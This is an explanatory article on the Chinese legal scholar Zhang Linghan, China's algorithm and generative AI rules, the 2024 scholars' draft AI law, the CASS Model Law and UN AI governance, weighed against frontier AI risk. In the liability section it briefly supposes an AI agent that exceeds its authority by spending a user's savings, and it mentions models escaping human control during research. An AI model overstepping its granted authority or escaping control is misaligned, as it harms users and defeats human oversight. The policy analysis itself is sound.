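# Zhang Linghan, China's draft AI law and frontier AI risk

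## Zhang Linghan's work on algorithm and platform rules

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a Chinese legal scholar and professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. She works on the regulation of algorithms, online platforms and artificial intelligence. She is known abroad for serving on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and as the first-listed author of the 2024 scholars' draft, an unofficial text for a Chinese AI law that she and six co-authors published that March. Before then, she had spent years working on platform regulation, meaning rules for online services that recommend, rank or host content, goods or work.

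That order of events could be read simply as a platform specialist turning to frontier AI risk, which is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI models through misuse or loss of human control. Testing that reading requires knowing what Zhang worked on before and what sort of law her field produced.

Zhang earned all her law degrees at Jilin University and was a visiting scholar at Cornell. The China University of Political Science and Law (2022) listed her fields as civil and commercial law and data law on a staff page it has since updated. Her books include one on tort liability for online virtual property and *Governing Power*, on the regulation of algorithms. She also sits on a legal advisory committee for cybersecurity at the Ministry of Public Security and an expert committee for communications technology at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

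### Algorithmic power

In 2019 Zhang published an article in the journal 法商研究 (*Studies in Law and Business*) on the rise, alienation and legal regulation of "algorithmic power". *算法透明层次论* (安, 2023), a study of algorithmic transparency, cites the article. "Alienation" (异化) is a legal term here for power that no longer serves the purpose that justified it. "Algorithmic power" expresses the idea that a program that ranks or scores people can affect them in some of the ways an official can, without the procedures that bind an official. In a 2020 article, Zhang extended this concern to government, examining automated decisions and administrative due process. Due process here means the duties a public office owes people before it decides against them, such as giving notice and reasons.

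In *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, 郝 (2023), who cites the 2020 article, objects that scholars cannot agree on what algorithmic power is and that the proposals built on the concept have never become a rigorous scheme. 郝 instead proposes weighing private rights, public power and the private power of companies together.

In *Progressive AI regulation*, an essay for China Daily that she signed as director of her university's Institute for AI Law and Governance, Zhang (2026) lists the harms of recommendation algorithms as information bubbles, manipulation of public opinion, unfair competition and opaque decisions. For synthetic media, she gives the central role to the service provider, which must also make sure that its technology suppliers and users comply. The regulatory tools she describes are filing with the regulator, security assessment, risk monitoring, labels on synthetic content and penalties. She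 was looking back on rules already in force, so the essay is better evidence of what she now thinks they were for than of what she urged in 2019. Still, it closely fits the titles of her earlier work. In both, the danger lies in what an organisation does to people through software, far more than in how capable the software is.

Zhang continued to work on algorithm regulation after large models arrived. In *算法技术的法律规制*, 陈 and 张 (2024) called for algorithm rules that vary with the setting and for algorithms that are fairer, more transparent and easier to explain. The work came out of a joint project between the Hangzhou Internet Court and Zhang's university.

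### Three sets of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting of all three sets of rules in this field. The first, on recommendation algorithms, came into force on 1 March 2022. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows it back to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app that picked stories by algorithm. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* replied the same month that the age of algorithms needed editors all the more, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The Communist Party had always been able to hold some person responsible for a prominent story, but now a program was choosing the stories.

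The final rule reflects that quarrel. It requires providers to have a way for staff to intervene in lists of top searches and hot topics so that the lists fit "mainstream value orientations". Other complaints also shaped the rule. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described couriers who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by an algorithm, and advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that this article was the reason the rule protects the pay and rest of workers scheduled by software. The rule also gives users the right to turn off recommendations and to receive an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights, and it forbids unreasonable price discrimination. The text does not use the words "artificial intelligence".

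The second set of rules, in force since 10 January 2023, covers "deep synthesis" software, which generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The rules grew out of alarm over face-swap videos. Providers must watermark what their systems produce, add a visible label where the content could mislead, check both prompts and outputs, and remind users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. The rules also cover firms that supply the underlying technology to those providers.

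OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after officials had signed the deep synthesis rules. The CAC had published draft measures on generative AI by April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August. They require lawful training data, safeguards against discriminatory or illegal output, and a channel for complaints. They apply only to services open to the public in China. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the measures do not cover companies that only do research or use a model only internally. Zhang similarly describes the measures as aimed mainly at the service and its content, while leaving room for model development.

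### One service through algorithm filing

Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, publishes a "hot search" list of what its users are looking up and talking about. The list's ranking algorithm is a useful example for explaining algorithm filing (备案), the duty to register certain algorithms with the CAC.

The company must first decide whether its service has what the rules call "public opinion properties" or a capacity for social mobilisation. A list that shows millions of people what everyone else is discussing plainly qualifies. According to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), the provider then has ten working days from the start of service to file on a website that went live the day the first rules took effect. The provider must give the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service and where it uses the algorithm.

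Companies must also submit a good deal of information to the registry that is not made public. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, reconstructed these requirements from screenshots in the CAC's user manual. A company must name every open-source and in-house data set it trained the algorithm on and give the source of each, state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the state receives the code.

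According to Weibo's public entry, the algorithm adds search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed this. The CAC published the first thirty such entries in August 2022. Chinese lawyers have also complained about the system. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that its legal nature is disputed, the required contents are unclear and proper disclosure is missing. In August 2025, Beijing's municipal internet regulator told platforms to publish the purpose and basic workings of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

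For frontier AI risk, the important part of these rules is their trigger. 解 and colleagues say all three sets of rules are triggered by influence on public opinion or the capacity to mobilise people. Weibo has to file its formula, which is a few additions and a multiplication, and the first batch of entries even included apps that recommend parenting tips. Under the generative AI measures, a laboratory would not have to file a model that only its own staff used, however capable the model was. Capability can matter indirectly, since a better chatbot attracts more users and so has more influence, but the rules do not measure capability itself.

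The 2023 measures on generative AI carried over the existing filing duty, but Sheehan reports that officials began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model. This made the filing duty close to a licensing requirement. Angela Huyue Zhang goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and calls it one.

The tests behind this near-licence largely concerned content. A draft standard of October 2023 would have required that less than 4 percent of each training data set be objectionable. It would also have required that more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts, on topics such as politics, ideology, race and gender, be acceptable. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued its technical document in February 2024, with sections on training data, the model and safety measures. 贾, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*,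 regards it as the first national text to specify what an algorithm assessment should contain, though it is not binding.

Filing could still serve another purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the registry as scaffolding that makes each later regulation, including a national AI law, easier to build. A legislature could add questions about dangerous capabilities to the form that companies already fill in, though none of the three sets of rules included such questions.

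### Safety, security and 安全

The document that Weibo uploads is a 安全 self-assessment. 安全 can mean either safety (the system does no harm by accident) or security (nobody attacks it, or uses it to attack others), which makes Chinese AI policy harder to follow in translation. Sheehan notes that only context shows which sense is meant, and that some bodies intend both, such as the committee on AI 安全 that an industry alliance set up in September 2023.

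In the filing system, "safety" has an even broader meaning. The CAC has not published what a self-assessment must cover. Sheehan and Du think it may deal largely with control over public expression, though it could also cover misuse of generative models and attacks on them. So a Chinese text that calls for "AI safety" may be referring to a model that escapes human control, a leak of personal data or a chatbot that departs from the official line on politics. The harms a text names are a better guide to its meaning than the term itself, and this also applies to Zhang's writing.

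Zhang Linghan writes that regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios", and she counts this among the features of the Chinese approach. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about harms that have not yet happened, so regulators who wait for observable risks will tend to act late on such harms. Angela Huyue Zhang makes a related criticism of Chinese AI law generally, that its leniency toward industry may leave gaps that lead to accidents or even disasters.

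### Her part in the rules

TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024), a profile in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, mentions China's early algorithm rules and the draft AI law, then attributes "much of that progress" to her influence. This groups rules that the state issued with a draft that scholars wrote. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* states that the draft has no legal effect.

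Zhang's university states that she has taken part for years in legislative consultations on algorithms, platforms, data and AI, but it doesn't name any specific rules. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author calls her a close friend, also describes her as active in consultations on AI regulation. Her two advisory posts are with ministries that co-signed all three sets of rules, which would have given her a way to reach the drafters. But the CAC drafted the rules, and the university lists no post for her there.

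Sheehan's history of the first two sets of rules never mentions Zhang. It traces the idea of a registry to Liu Deliang, a legal academic who called for one in 2016 after a student died following treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Another possible source is an expert who told the CAC about New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The Carnegie Endowment lists a government think tank and an institute at Tsinghua University as notable outside contributors. Zhang's absence from these accounts proves little, because the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and does not always publish their names. She seems to have been one of many advisers, probably a well-placed one, but nothing in these accounts ties a particular clause to her.

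### From a scholars' proposal to a law

Consultation matters a lot for rules of this kind because so few people have to agree to them. They are departmental rules, which rank below statutes. A bureau of the CAC writes a text, circulates it inside the agency and to other ministries, publishes it for comment, revises it and issues it, often with other agencies co-signing. The recommendation rules went from public draft to signature in about four months.

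A comprehensive AI law, meaning a single national statute, would have to go through a much longer process. Only the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee can pass one. Scholars can publish a complete draft at any time, but it has no formal standing, and officials may borrow from it or ignore it. The official process usually starts when the State Council, China's cabinet, puts a bill on its annual legislative plan. A ministry drafts the bill, the Ministry of Justice reviews it and settles disputes between departments, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the Standing Committee. The committee ordinarily reads a bill three times, with drafts published for comment between readings, before it votes and the president signs. The committee also has its own legislative plan, but both plans state only intentions, and a bill can stay on either for years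 or be dropped.

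## The 2024 scholars' draft and its safety provisions

Zhang's group published its draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), on 16 March 2024. It has 96 articles in nine chapters and leaves the date of entry into force blank. Five of her six co-authors also teach at Chinese universities. The other, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

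Scholars usually put forward two or three such drafts before an important law passes, according to the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper that covered the launch. Concordia AI reports in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that officials from the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, the CAC and the foreign and science ministries attended a later meeting on this draft. Their attendance is weak evidence of influence, though. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) wrote a draft law on personal information in 2005 at a government office's request. Graham Webster writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) that the effort then stalled for years, and that little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

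### Zhang's case for a law that promotes development

Zhang gave her own reasons in a 2024 law journal article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"). She argues that the law should aim to promote development and put people at its centre. Because it is uncertain how AI will develop, she wants a law of general provisions (总则式), which states principles and basic institutions and leaves most of the detail for later. Regulators would start with controls that suit China's present stage and improve them step by step.

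That May, she and five of her co-drafters explained their thinking further in a set of short essays, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), in Beihang University's social science journal. Zhang's essay discusses the official slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She describes China as a leader that is still catching up, and concludes that the law should lighten AI companies' duties, leave them some room for error and excuse some of their liability. Cheng wants the law's articles kept general, "better coarse than fine" (宜粗不宜细), while separate legislation sets detailed rules for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

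The draft follows this plan closely. Eighteen articles promote the industry, with measures such as public computing power for small firms, tax credits and support for AI insurance. Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted data without permission or payment, as long as they use it for a purpose other than its original one, do not unreasonably harm the owner and clearly note the source. Eight articles set out special duties for the most important AI.

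Article 61 introduces the stages by requiring regulators to grade AI according to its importance and potential harm, and to adjust the grades as technology changes. This is probably the most useful part of Zhang's plan for frontier risk, since officials could tighten the grading as models improve without going back to the legislature. However, the draft doesn't specify any development that would require them to do so.

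### Duties for all AI and for critical AI

Article 42 requires every developer and provider within the law's scope to assess security risks before offering a product or service. The assessment covers possible bias or discrimination, effects on the public interest and individual rights, whether the company has carried out the ethics review that the law requires, and whether its protective measures are legal, effective and in proportion to the risk. A company may do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It must repeat the assessment after a significant change and keep the report for three years, but it doesn't have to send the report to anyone. Under Article 43, companies must deal with security incidents at once and promptly report major ones. The draft leaves the reporting procedure to government departments and does not define a major incident.

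Heavier duties fall on "critical AI", which Article 50 divides into four kinds:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models (large models on which many applications are built) that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations add

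The clause on foundation models bears most directly on frontier risk, and it sets no numerical threshold. Two of its tests, compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), are rough proxies for capability. The third, scale of use, is closer to the public-influence trigger in the platform rules. If a model has to meet all three tests, a very capable model with few users would not count as critical under this clause. In her May essay, Zhang paraphrases the clause as covering foundation models at a certain level of *capability*, which would be a better test for frontier risk, but the article itself isn't worded that way.

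Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results. Under Article 53, the provider has seven working days from receiving notice to register. The remaining duties in Articles 51 to 57 are mostly organisational. The provider must build in security measures from the planning stage, set up a security management body, name a responsible person, and assess risks at least once a year and report to the regulator. It must also tell users about risks it finds, give them a practical means of supervising the system, keep an emergency plan, and report mergers or closures so that the regulator can direct what happens to the AI. Regulators would test critical AI regularly, make random inspections and run emergency drills.

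Under Article 56, developers and providers of critical AI "may" interrupt its operation when necessary, but are not required to. If they do, they must resume operation promptly once they have removed the risk.

Under Article 82, a company that commits an ordinary violation receives a warning, is ordered to correct the violation and has its illegal income confiscated. If it refuses to comply, it can be fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the fine can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, and regulators may suspend the business or have its licence revoked. Individual managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan and banned from senior posts. The power to suspend a business lets the state stop a dangerous service, but only after the company has seriously broken the law. Article 93 allows reduced penalties, or none, for companies that run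 an effective compliance system and cooperate.

Article 85 makes a provider of ordinary AI liable to compensate for harm if it failed in its duties under the law. For critical AI, the article reverses the burden of proof, so the provider is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The reversal helps injured people, who can rarely see how a model was built or tested, and gives companies a reason to document their precautions. But a lawsuit requires a victim and a company that can pay, and the worst frontier harms could exceed what any company could pay.

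Much of this has counterparts in the rules for platforms, Zhang's earlier field, including the assessments, registration, labels on synthetic content and rights to an explanation. Article 37 forbids employers to dismiss workers based solely on AI output or to use AI to extend working hours illegally, which addresses the same concern as the protections for couriers. Under Article 87, as in the takedown procedure for online platforms, someone whose rights a user has infringed with AI can notify the provider, which must then act or share liability for the further damage.

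### General AI in Article 77

The draft departs most clearly from platform law in Article 77, which requires developers of general AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", assess its safety regularly, report the results to the regulator, and make the AI more transparent and explainable. Value alignment means shaping a model's behaviour to fit human values and intentions. Under this article, at least, the assessments must consider the system's capabilities as well as its risks.

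The Chinese term for general AI (通用人工智能) is also the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the English translation uses both. Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. The large chatbots of 2024 arguably already met this definition, in which case Article 77 would have applied from the law's first day. A reader who takes the term to mean a future machine with human-like intelligence would think Article 77 did not yet apply to anything.

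Article 77 doesn't specify any result that would require a developer to stop training or hold back a release, and it doesn't say what the regulator should do with a worrying report. It is in a chapter on "special application scenarios", after articles on news, medicine, social media bots, self-driving cars and social credit. Concordia AI counts the article among the provisions relevant to frontier safety, which seems fair. A regulator that received such reports would know far more about the most capable models than one that received only algorithm filings, but its power to act on the reports would have to come from elsewhere in the law.

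### One model, three kinds of release

Suppose a Chinese company trains a foundation model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software better than most professionals can.

If the company sells access to the model as a closed service, most of the draft applies. The company does not need approval to launch the model, but it must assess the risks first and, if the model counts as general AI, report its safety assessments. Once the state designates the model as critical, the company must register it, assess it every year and accept inspections. If the company discovers a customer breaking into a hospital's computers, Article 46 requires it to warn, restrict or cut off the customer and to report the matter. The hospital can sue, and the company must then prove that it was not at fault. If the company knew of a serious danger and did nothing, it could also face punitive damages.

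Now suppose the company releases the same model online as free, open-source AI. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law, so the company would not have to assess risks, do alignment work or report incidents, even though the model is just as capable and the company can no longer cut off the person attacking the hospital. Under Article 90, the provider of a foundation model shares liability if it knows that others are using the model illegally and fails to act, unless the model is open source. A firm that builds a paid product on the free model would take on the duties of a provider, but if an attacker runs the model privately, no provider would have those duties.

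In the third case, the company keeps the model in its laboratory and uses it only for research. Article 95 also excludes "AI scientific research activities", so the company has no obligations under the law, whatever its researchers find. Han Xuzhi, the co-drafter who explains the exclusions in the May essays, says the law covers development intended to lead to a product but not pure research that never becomes one. It is less clear whether the law covers a company that uses the model only to write its own software, since that is not scientific research and gives outsiders no product.

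That leaves the draft controlling only commercial services, where the provider can already watch its users and switch the model off. The draft covers developers of products as well as public services, so it applies at an earlier stage than the 2023 measures on generative AI. But misuse is hardest to reverse when a model is released openly, and a model could escape human control during research, before there is any product. Other Chinese law would still apply in both cases, including the criminal law against the attacker, but the draft would add nothing to it.

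### Why the drafters kept the rules light

Han argues that without the research exclusion, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality rules written for companies. Han also argues that whoever releases an open-source model has little control over what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community, on which the whole industry relies.

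The same fact supports the opposite conclusion. If a developer loses control of a model at release, it can act only before then, when testing and alignment take place. Han's argument works well against making open-source developers answer for every later misuse, but much less well against asking the few that build the largest models to test them first. The draft could have kept that one duty for open models above the Article 50 level.

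Cheng's reasons are mainly economic. Chinese AI firms are catching up under sustained American pressure, and uniform regulation would slow them down. It can also favour large firms, because small ones are short of computing power, data and staff. Companies complain, too, that existing assessments and ethics reviews overlap. None of these objections depends on frontier risk being small, and a law that imposed requirements only on the largest developers would address most of them.

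Zhao Jingwu of Beihang and Zhou Ruijue, who was not one of the drafters, argue that even with stronger systems such as Sora and Claude, the risks of generative AI have settled into known types and have not gone far beyond what legislators imagined. If that is right, a light law with adjustable grades is sensible. But they were judging the models of early 2024, and concerns about frontier risk are mostly about later models.

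Yang Jianjun, the co-drafter who wrote the essay on safety, gives safety more weight and wants it addressed throughout the law. Yang lists leaks of private data, algorithms that nobody can explain and misuse of the technology as typical problems, but does not list loss of human control. The drafters evidently knew the terms used in frontier safety, since they included value alignment in Article 77, but their explanations mostly cover harms that Zhang's field had dealt with for years.

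### The CASS Model Law

The CASS Model Law, the other unofficial text, shows that Chinese scholars were also considering stronger controls. A team under Zhou Hui at CASS published version 1.0 in August 2023, seven months before Zhang's group published its draft. Its main instrument is a "negative list" of AI products and services. Article 24, as translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), would require a government permit to research, develop or provide anything on the list. Applicants would need safety staff, emergency procedures and technical means of keeping the AI under control. The regulator would normally decide within 45 days, and could suspend a permit after a major incident and revoke it if the problems continued.

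Version 1.0 also contains two provisions with no real equivalent in the 2024 scholars' draft. Providers of listed AI must ensure that humans can take over from an automated system at any time. Developers of foundation models must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their work. Version 1.0 reverses the burden of proof for AI in general, whereas the scholars' draft does so only for critical AI. Its maximum fines, 50 million yuan or 4 percent of revenue, are close to those in the scholars' draft.

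If the hacking model were on the list, the company would need a permit even to develop it, and the regulator could refuse. The draft leaves the list to the regulator, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, found it unclear on how officials would draw the list up. Article 23 does tell them to consider the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained the AI. These criteria concern security rather than safety, so they fit a stolen hacking model well but are poorly suited to a model that causes harm on its own.

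The two texts also differ on who should regulate. The Model Law creates a National AI Office. Zhou Hui argues that a single authority would avoid having many agencies regulate the same thing, which Chinese officials call "nine dragons ruling the waters". The 2024 scholars' draft leaves each ministry in charge of its own field, with a coordination mechanism above them. This arrangement is easier to adopt because no ministry loses its powers. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any single field, so it could end up with several regulators or with none that takes responsibility.

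Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, call the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the 2024 scholars' draft flexible and favourable to innovation. They say the scholars' draft imposes compliance duties only once the state has designated an AI as critical. That is true of Articles 51 to 57, but the risk assessment in Article 42 also applies to ordinary AI.

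The Model Law has since become somewhat more favourable to industry. Under version 2.0, of April 2024, AI outside the negative list needs filing only above a certain number of users, and research outside the list needs no filing. Providers of free, open-source AI can have their liability reduced or removed if they meet certain conditions, whereas Article 95 of the scholars' draft simply excludes them. Legal Daily reported that version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe new protections for whistleblowers and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. They kept the negative list and its permits.

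### The contrast with the EU AI Act

Zhang's group launched its draft days after the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act, and Cheng told the Global Times how the two differed. The EU act sorts AI into four levels of risk, bans some uses outright and names eight high-risk areas, while the Chinese draft focuses on critical AI. Cheng described the European approach as comprehensive and strict government regulation that was out of touch with industrial practice.

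The draft avoids outright bans on kinds of AI. Article 76, for example, allows social credit scoring by AI within limits, although Yang's essay argues for preventing AI social scoring systems. On the largest models, however, the contrast is weaker than it sounded at the launch. Two months later Cheng cited the EU Act approvingly, as a law that places most of its duties on high-risk AI and singles out general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Cheng also pointed to the 2023 American executive order, whose compulsory disclosures, in Cheng's account, applied only to models more capable than GPT-4. Article 50 likewise reserves special duties for the largest models, but leaves the regulator to set the size threshold.

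## The UN advisory body and her statements on AI risk

Zhang joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, about five months before her group published its draft. The UN Secretary-General had first proposed such a body in 2020. It was set up to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations, and had no power to issue rules. Soon after her appointment, Zhang told the Global Times in *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023) that the body's 39 members represented 33 countries and included 20 women. The other member from China was Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned that AI could cause human extinction.

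Members of the UN AI Advisory Body served as individuals, not as representatives of their organisations, though Zhang told the Global Times that she was honoured to represent China. Her remarks on international governance stay close to her government's position, and it is hard to tell how far they are also her own view. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflects a majority consensus that no member has to endorse in full, so it can't show what Zhang thinks about any one risk.

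### The 2024 report and the new UN bodies

Most of the report's seven recommendations concern shared knowledge, discussion between governments and help for poorer countries. An international scientific panel would report regularly on AI's capabilities and risks, and governments would hold a regular policy dialogue. The report also proposed an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' expertise, a global fund, a framework for AI training data and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

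The report focuses on who is vulnerable to a harm and who should answer for it, rather than singling out frontier AI risk as the main problem. This approach applies equally to biased decisions and autonomous weapons. The report comes closest to frontier risk in its discussion of an international AI agency. The members did not yet recommend creating one, but they thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Like the scholars' draft, the report does not specify how serious the risks would have to be.

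The first two recommendations led to new institutions within two years. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (People's Daily, 2026). The panel's 40 experts convened in February 2026 and issued a preliminary report on 1 July. Its main finding, as summarised in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026), is that AI is progressing faster than scientists can fully understand it and that nobody can guarantee it will not cause harm.

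The dialogue met in Geneva for two days that month. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Secretary-General António Guterres named "killer robots" as his chief concern and then told the opening session that this may be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist. So by 2026 the UN was talking about severe harm more urgently than the advisory body had in 2024. Its new bodies assess and discuss, but neither has the enforcement powers that the 2024 report considered for an agency.

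### Zhang's view of risk in 2023 and 2024

Zhang's Global Times interview appeared on 9 November 2023, a week after 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. She welcomed the declaration as an important step but did not discuss its warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. She argued that countries should cooperate because AI risks cross borders even when governments are on bad terms. She wanted them to start where they already agreed, and noted that China and the United States both favoured watermarks on AI-generated content and assessments before release.

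The newspaper also asked her about a remark in TIME that people in China voice concern about advanced AI less often than people in the West. Zhang replied that China was still a follower in the AI industry, which made Western concern easier to understand. Presumably she meant that the countries building the most advanced systems meet new dangers first. She gave a reason for the difference in concern but did not say whether the concern was justified. Her answer also implies that Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models catch up, which gives a rough way to test her later statements.

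Zhang added that Chinese law had always paid attention to AI risks, citing the Data Security Law and the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. She was more specific about risks that depend on language. A Chinese chatbot has to screen out ambiguous or sarcastic content and insulting slang, she said, while a model that works mainly in English may distort the meaning when it translates. Developers who test only in English could easily miss these problems, but they are problems of content and would exist even in a fairly weak model.

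At the time, some Chinese AI scientists had joined Western colleagues in calling for an international regulator, with compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems. Zhang did not reject the idea of a regulator, but said it was "still too early" to discuss what kind countries could build, since they were still negotiating. She expected mechanisms under the UN to have the best chance of winning agreement. The UN report took a similar position ten months later, though nothing shows that Zhang was responsible for that part.

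In 2024 she argued more firmly for the UN, telling a seminar in June that it should be the most important international organisation in AI governance, according to TIME. TIME also reports that she has spoken out for regulating military AI and for giving every country, however small, a say in global standards. Military AI can cause severe harm, but it overlaps only partly with frontier AI risk, because a fairly simple targeting system can kill people by mistake while doing the job its operators gave it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that China has traditionally preferred to deal with AI through the UN, so her support for a central UN role is weak evidence of a personal change of direction.

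The best evidence that Zhang's views shifted in this period is Article 77 of the draft law, on general AI. But she was one of seven authors, and her own article that year argued mainly for promoting development.

### Labels and AI companions

Much of Zhang's public writing in 2025 dealt with content rules. In March the CAC and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, effective 1 September. Geopolitechs translated her article explaining them. An explicit label, such as a caption on a video, shows people that AI made the content. An implicit label in the file's metadata records who generated and distributed it. The company that runs the AI service adds both, and users must declare AI-generated material when they post it.

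Platforms must check user uploads for AI-generated content. If the metadata identifies a video as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If the metadata contains no label but the user declares the video, the platform warns that it may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that Zhang disclosed the drafters had paid a lot of attention to the platform's duties when an uploader omits the label. She presumably knew this from taking part in the consultations or from people who had. She also described the labelling rules as a continuation of the three earlier sets of rules.

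The dangers she names in the article are deepfakes and false information. Her examples include a Hong Kong fraud in which criminals faked a video conference with a company's executives and stole up to HK$200 million. Labels would do little against a criminal who generates a video privately, but they help platforms slow down a rumour and police trace it. Labels would not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon or from acting against its developer's wishes.

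Zhang goes further in an April 2026 China Daily essay, writing that the risks of generative AI may arise unpredictably because one system can be used in so many settings. This unpredictability makes general-purpose models difficult to regulate. The risks she lists range from misinformation to economic and social disruption, and the newest comes from AI companions that imitate human conversation. She writes that users may become emotionally dependent on them and withdraw from other people, and that a companion could gradually shape its users' values. She supports new rules that require such services to disclose that they are AI and to give more protection to children and the elderly.

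In the essay she prefers acting on observable risks, but this may not be her full view of what a law should do, since she was describing China's approach in a state newspaper. She does not mention loss of control, although the essay ends by mentioning the challenge of regulating AI "at the frontier" and would have been a natural place to discuss it.

### Liability for AI agents

Zhang comes closest to discussing frontier AI risk in a July 2026 interview with The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, which asked who is responsible when an AI agent does something wrong on its own initiative. An agent is a system that can plan, use software tools and carry out tasks. Zhang would first consider whether the action fell within an authorisation that a person had genuinely and clearly given and had not withdrawn. In her view, ticking a box once would not authorise everything. She distinguishes limited from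 general permission and temporary from continuing permission, and would also consider the type of action and its level of risk.

Suppose a user authorises an AI agent to buy one train ticket. If it buys the right ticket, the law can treat the purchase as the user's own, at least where a statute or contract provides for this. If it spends the user's savings on a package tour, Zhang would also examine the companies that supplied the model, built the application and ran the platform. She would check whether they had set a risk threshold and a way to block the agent when it exceeded its authority, whether the agent had to ask for a second confirmation before a risky action, and whether a person could step in. Courts would divide liability for damage among developers, providers, deployers and users according to how much control each had, whether each took proper care, who benefited from the risk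 and how much each contributed to the harm.

A mechanism that stops an agent from exceeding its authority would also help against more dangerous behaviour, and companies that expect to be held liable for lacking one have a reason to build it. But Zhang uses these controls as evidence of whether a company took proper care, to help decide who pays after something has gone wrong. She does not propose testing agents for dangerous capabilities or holding back those that fail. Her scheme also starts from a user's permission, so it does not easily fit an agent that escapes a laboratory's test environment before it has any users.

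The rest of the interview is mostly about harms to individuals. Zhang discusses a case in which a chatbot gave a man wrong information about university admissions and generated a promise of compensation. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company and dismissed his claim. She wants the law to recognise "data information harm" (数据信息损害), a category for non-material injuries from misused personal data, discriminatory algorithms or false output, with standard compensation for typical cases. She also calls for independent checks on the algorithms that manage couriers and drivers. Two months later, at a legal forum, she praised the use of AI in Shenzhen's courts as a global benchmark, according to Sina's *深圳司法AI智能成为全球标杆样板* (2026).

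### Chinese scientists who warn of extreme risk

Zeng Yi, her Chinese colleague on the UN advisory body, speaks about AI very differently. Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that studies extreme AI risk, Zeng also signed a call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. In the 2026 People's Daily interview, Zeng argued that training a model on human feedback, the usual way to teach it human values, may well fail for superintelligence. Zeng preferred to slow down somewhat and wanted an international institution that could act effectively. Chinese state media evidently print such views, so censorship alone is unlikely to explain why Zhang's statements there lack them.

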